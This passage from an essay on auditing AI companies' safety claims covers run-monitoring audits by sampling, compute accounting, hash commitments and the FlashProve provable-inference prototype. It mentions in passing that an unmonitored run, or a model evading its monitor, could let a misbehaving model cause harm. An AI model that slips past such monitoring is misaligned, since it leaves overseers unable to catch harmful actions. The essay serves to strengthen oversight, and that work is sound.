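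The criteria a reviewer tests against matter a great deal. Suppose a framework promises that the safety case for a model will stay accurate after release. A reviewer can hardly test that promise as written. Homewood and colleagues would break it down into controls, such as naming two employees to monitor the safety case and reviewing the threats every quarter, and the reviewer would then test a random sample of them. But the company, or a firm it hires, would write the list and could fill it with easy items, so the reviewer should also ask whether the controls together would be enough to fulfill the promise.

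The public would learn almost nothing from a minimalist review. The company could choose when an accounting firm read its board minutes, and could announce the review without disclosing the result. Such a review probably would not have found the model that OpenAI left unmonitored, because board minutes don't list individual runs. The paper acknowledges that high-level documents give limited assurance and that a company might schedule an occasional review for when it expects to do well, but still presents the minimalist version as a realistic first step.

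Even the comprehensive package lets the company decide beforehand which areas are "key". None of the three packages includes the paper's strictest option, which would hold up work until the company complied in every area. Leaving that option out is defensible, since one late meeting shouldn't block a release, but every company should count monitoring as a key area.

### Auditing the claim that every run is monitored

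Suppose a company states that "every run of a covered model is monitored" but keeps its run list and monitoring logs private. An auditor must first establish what the statement means. A run might be one training job or one task that an agent carries out. "Monitored" might mean that a program recorded the run, or that it examined every action and could alert someone on duty. Without clear definitions, the company could pass an audit of the weaker claim while readers assume the auditor checked the stronger one.

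Next, the auditor gets the list of runs for a set period, such as July to September. Software may be able to compare the whole list with the monitoring logs. But a run can appear in the logs even if the monitor covered only part of it. Checking that the monitor covered the entire run may take a person an hour per run, so the auditor does this only for a sample.

Suppose the list has 20,000 runs and 1% of them were unmonitored. A randomly chosen run has a 99% chance of being monitored, and the chance that 300 such runs were all monitored is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The auditor therefore finds at least one unmonitored run with probability

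1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The check depends on the auditor drawing the runs at random, without the company knowing in advance which ones will be chosen. The length of the list hardly matters, provided it is much longer than the sample.

One unmonitored run would disprove the claim, but a clean sample of 300 supports only the statement that, with about 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of the listed runs went unmonitored, which could still mean nearly 200 runs. If the real figure were 0.1%, or 20 runs, a sample of that size would include an unmonitored run only about 26% of the time, and the auditor would need to sample about 3,000 runs to raise that chance to 95%. A single unmonitored run may be enough for a misbehaving model to cause harm, so the auditor should also check every run of the most dangerous kinds.

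This assumes that the list is complete. Suppose instead that the company monitored all 20,000 listed runs, but staff also carried out 200 runs that were neither listed nor monitored. About 1% of all runs were unmonitored, as before, but the auditor's chance of finding one falls from 95% to zero, even if they check every run on the list. This could easily happen without dishonesty. If one registration step both adds a run to the list and switches on the monitor, a team that skips the step leaves its runs unlisted and unmonitored.

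To test whether the list is complete, the auditor needs a source other than the list. Every run uses chips, so the auditor could pick 300 random hours of chip time from the hardware records and ask which run used each one. If unlisted runs took up 1% of chip time, the auditor would again have a 95% chance of finding one. But small runs use little chip time. If the 200 unlisted runs took up only 0.05% of it, the chance would be about 14%. The auditor would also miss anything staff ran on rented machines outside the hardware records.

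Brundage and colleagues call this kind of tracking compute accounting. They say it is technically hard, and that at the lower levels auditors will probably have to trust what a company says about its computing. An AAL-2 audit could therefore support a claim about the runs on the list, but a claim about "every run" needs an audit closer to AAL-3. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that would record evidence of each pass through a model and link it to the hardware and time. With such records, an auditor would depend much less on the company's own list.

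Even full coverage would not show whether the monitor detects misbehavior. To test that, the auditor would have to stage misbehavior, for instance by having a test agent try to copy files it shouldn't touch, and count how often the monitor flagged it.

### Committing to a list without revealing it

An auditor who asks for a control list may get one that somebody tidied up the night before. A company can rule this out with a hash commitment, a standard tool of cryptography:

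1. The company saves its control list as a file and adds a long random value.
2. It runs the two together through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns data of any length into a fingerprint of 64 letters and digits. The same data always gives the same fingerprint. Changing one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint.
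3. It publishes the fingerprint, with the date, and keeps the list and the random value private.
4. Months later, it shows the list and the random value to an auditor.
5. The auditor runs both through the same function. If the result matches the published fingerprint, the list is the one the company had on that date.

The random value prevents guessing. If the company committed to an alarm setting between 1 and 1,000 without a random value, an attacker could compute all 1,000 fingerprints in an instant and see which one matched. Adding the random value forces the attacker to also guess a number too long for any computer to find by trial.

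A matching fingerprint proves only that the list is unchanged, not that the controls on it were adequate or that anyone followed them. A company could also publish fingerprints of five lists and later reveal only the most flattering one, so it should number its commitments and state publicly what each one covers.

Used properly, commitments could settle some disputes that outsiders now can't. During the argument over GPT‑5.3‑Codex, nobody outside OpenAI could tell when the company had adopted its narrow reading of its own rule. If OpenAI had been publishing fingerprints of the Safety Advisory Group's minutes, it could have shown an auditor the relevant page and proved that the page existed by a certain date. Commitments would also work well for the unredacted texts that California makes companies keep for five years. In the monitoring audit, the company should commit to its run list before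 the auditor draws the sample, so that it can't alter the list once it knows which runs the auditor wants.

Hash commitments cost almost nothing. Srivastava writes in *I built a cryptographic audit receipt for Claude Mythos* that Anthropic already uses them to prove that it had found software flaws before it disclosed them. The small open-source tool falsify applies the same method to tests. A developer records the measure, the pass mark and the data before a test, and anyone can check afterward that the pass mark hasn't changed.

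### Proving which model gave an answer

Proving what a computer did with a private file is much harder than committing to a document with a hash. In November 2026 Anthropic released a prototype, FlashProve, that can do this for one kind of computation. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the problem FlashProve addresses, which is that a user can't check that a reply came from the model the provider names. An evaluator has much the same problem, since the model it tested may not be the one customers get.

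*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) describes FlashProve's two stages. The provider first publishes a commitment to one exact set of model weights. Then, for each request, it produces a proof that those weights gave the output. The proof is a zkSNARK, a type of cryptographic proof that is quick to check and reveals nothing about the private data behind it, in this case the weights. A user can check the proof with only the commitment, the request and the reply.

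Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available Meta model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token (a word or piece of a word). Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the measurements:

| Step | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once per model, good for about 16 million requests |
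| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 chip |
| Extra chip time | About 72 times that of running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking a proof | About 17 seconds on an ordinary processor |

This is much faster than earlier methods. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) reported that the best comparable methods were thousands of times slower than running the model. According to Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026), the only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

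Proving every reply would still be far too expensive for a company with hundreds of millions of users. But FlashProve makes its proofs after the model has replied, so an auditor could pick replies at random and the provider could prove only those. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add about 7% to 9% to the provider's chip time. A provider that had secretly swapped models wouldn't know in advance which replies the auditor would pick.

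The prototype isn't ready for that yet. It handles at most 1,024 tokens of context and proves an integer version of the model, in which whole numbers replace the usual decimals. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that on two sets of text, this version's first choice of token differed from the ordinary model's in 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. A provider would therefore have to serve the integer version to customers or accept a looser test of whether a reply matches.

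Solberg also points to gaps in what a FlashProve proof covers. By default, the proof checks a single token, the one the model ranks as most likely to come next. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard. The proof doesn't check sampling, the controlled randomness most chatbots use to choose their words. If a provider cuts a reply short, the shortened reply still passes.

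Solberg has a competing system, Sable, to promote. It proves the whole reply, including the sampling and where the model stopped, but this takes 41 to 50 times as long as running Sable's own integer models, which are much smaller than Maverick. Its proofs also aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a company's private weights, so Sable is suitable only for open models, not Anthropic's or OpenAI's. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) is meant to cover random sampling and hidden prompts without revealing the weights, but it needed 450 seconds of chip time for a proof on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

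Anthropic's team wrote machine-checked proofs that the protocol is sound, but according to Pogorelec, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code all match. Someone still has to compare the three by hand.

The larger limit is that FlashProve proves only where an answer came from. Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026) points out that this doesn't make the answer true or the model safe. A company could commit to a badly behaved model and prove every one of its replies. The proof also doesn't cover the classifiers and monitors around the model, or who can copy the weights. One use Anthropic proposes is for regulators to check that the replies they see come from an approved model, but a company could run an unapproved model on other chips and never offer a proof.

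A classifier is a model too, so a company might one day prove cryptographically that a particular classifier had screened a request. Confidential computing, which *AViD Workshop 2026* describes, could be practical sooner. Some modern chips can attest to which software they are running and that nobody has tampered with it. This avoids most of the computation a cryptographic proof requires, but the auditor has to trust the chip and its maker.

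### Which method answers which question?

None of the methods answers all four of the basic questions about a control.

| Method | Does it exist? | Does the company follow it? | Does it work? | Is it enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public reporting | The company's word, with penalties in some places for lying | Weak, unless an incident or employee contradicts the company | Good for safeguards on public models, which anyone can attack | Anyone can join the argument, but often without the evidence |
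| Filing with a regulator only | The company's word, in more detail | Weak, unless the regulator inspects | Depends on the tests the company files | The regulator can decide, but the public can't check its reasons |
| Auditor's attestation | Strong, if the auditor sees the control in operation | Strong for the period sampled, if the list is complete | Strong, if the auditor tries to defeat the control | An opinion, unless there is an agreed standard |
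| Cryptographic proof | Proves that a document or set of weights existed, not that a control did | Near certainty for one narrow computation | No answer | No answer |

An auditor's attestation can verify the most about a private control, and cryptography is most useful for supporting it. A cryptographic commitment stops a company from changing its records before the auditor arrives, and a proof can show that the auditor tested the right model. Filing with a regulator also puts the results before a body that has the power to act on bad ones. If people doubt that the controls are enough, public reporting at least lets them say why.

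### Cost, expertise, leaks and false assurance

Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest companies. Even for the smallest developer that California's law fully covers, a $1 million audit would cost less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain, but these companies could afford even several times that amount. Homewood and colleagues point out that audits also take managers' and lawyers' time, and that some costs don't shrink with the size of the company, so audits could be too expensive for small developers.

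Skilled people are harder to find than money. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four high on experience with compliance reviews and low on knowledge of AI, and rate evaluation firms such as METR the other way round. Many of the people who know frontier AI best own shares in the companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar these shareholders from leading an audit but let them help with narrow technical tasks.

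Dividing the work between accountants and AI specialists would let the few available specialists cover more audits. Accountants can draw samples, inspect access records and trace chip time to runs, which doesn't require much knowledge of AI. The specialists, who know how a model might evade a monitor, could then spend their time trying to defeat the monitor. One firm should still sign the whole report, or each could blame the other for anything neither checked.

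Every outsider with access could leak information. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies can reduce the risk by keeping documents on their premises, logging what each auditor opens and showing different auditors different parts. They can also limit each auditor to what the task requires. An auditor counting monitored runs doesn't need to see the alarm settings, and one checking a fingerprint doesn't need to take a copy away.

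The most serious danger is false assurance, which can arise even when the auditor is honest and independent, because people can misread a correct result from any of these methods. They may take a clean sample to mean that every run is monitored, a matching fingerprint to mean that the controls are in place, or a valid FlashProve proof to mean that the system has been verified as safe. The word "proof" makes the last misreading especially likely.

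The best protection is to print the audit's limits next to its result. For the monitoring claim, the auditor could report that it checked 300 of the 20,000 runs listed for July to September and found complete monitoring records for all 300. It could also report that it traced 300 randomly chosen hours of chip time to listed runs. It would then say that it had not looked at rented machines or tested whether the monitor would catch sabotage. Readers could work out that records were unlikely to be incomplete for 1% or more of the listed runs, and they would know to ask about the rented machines.
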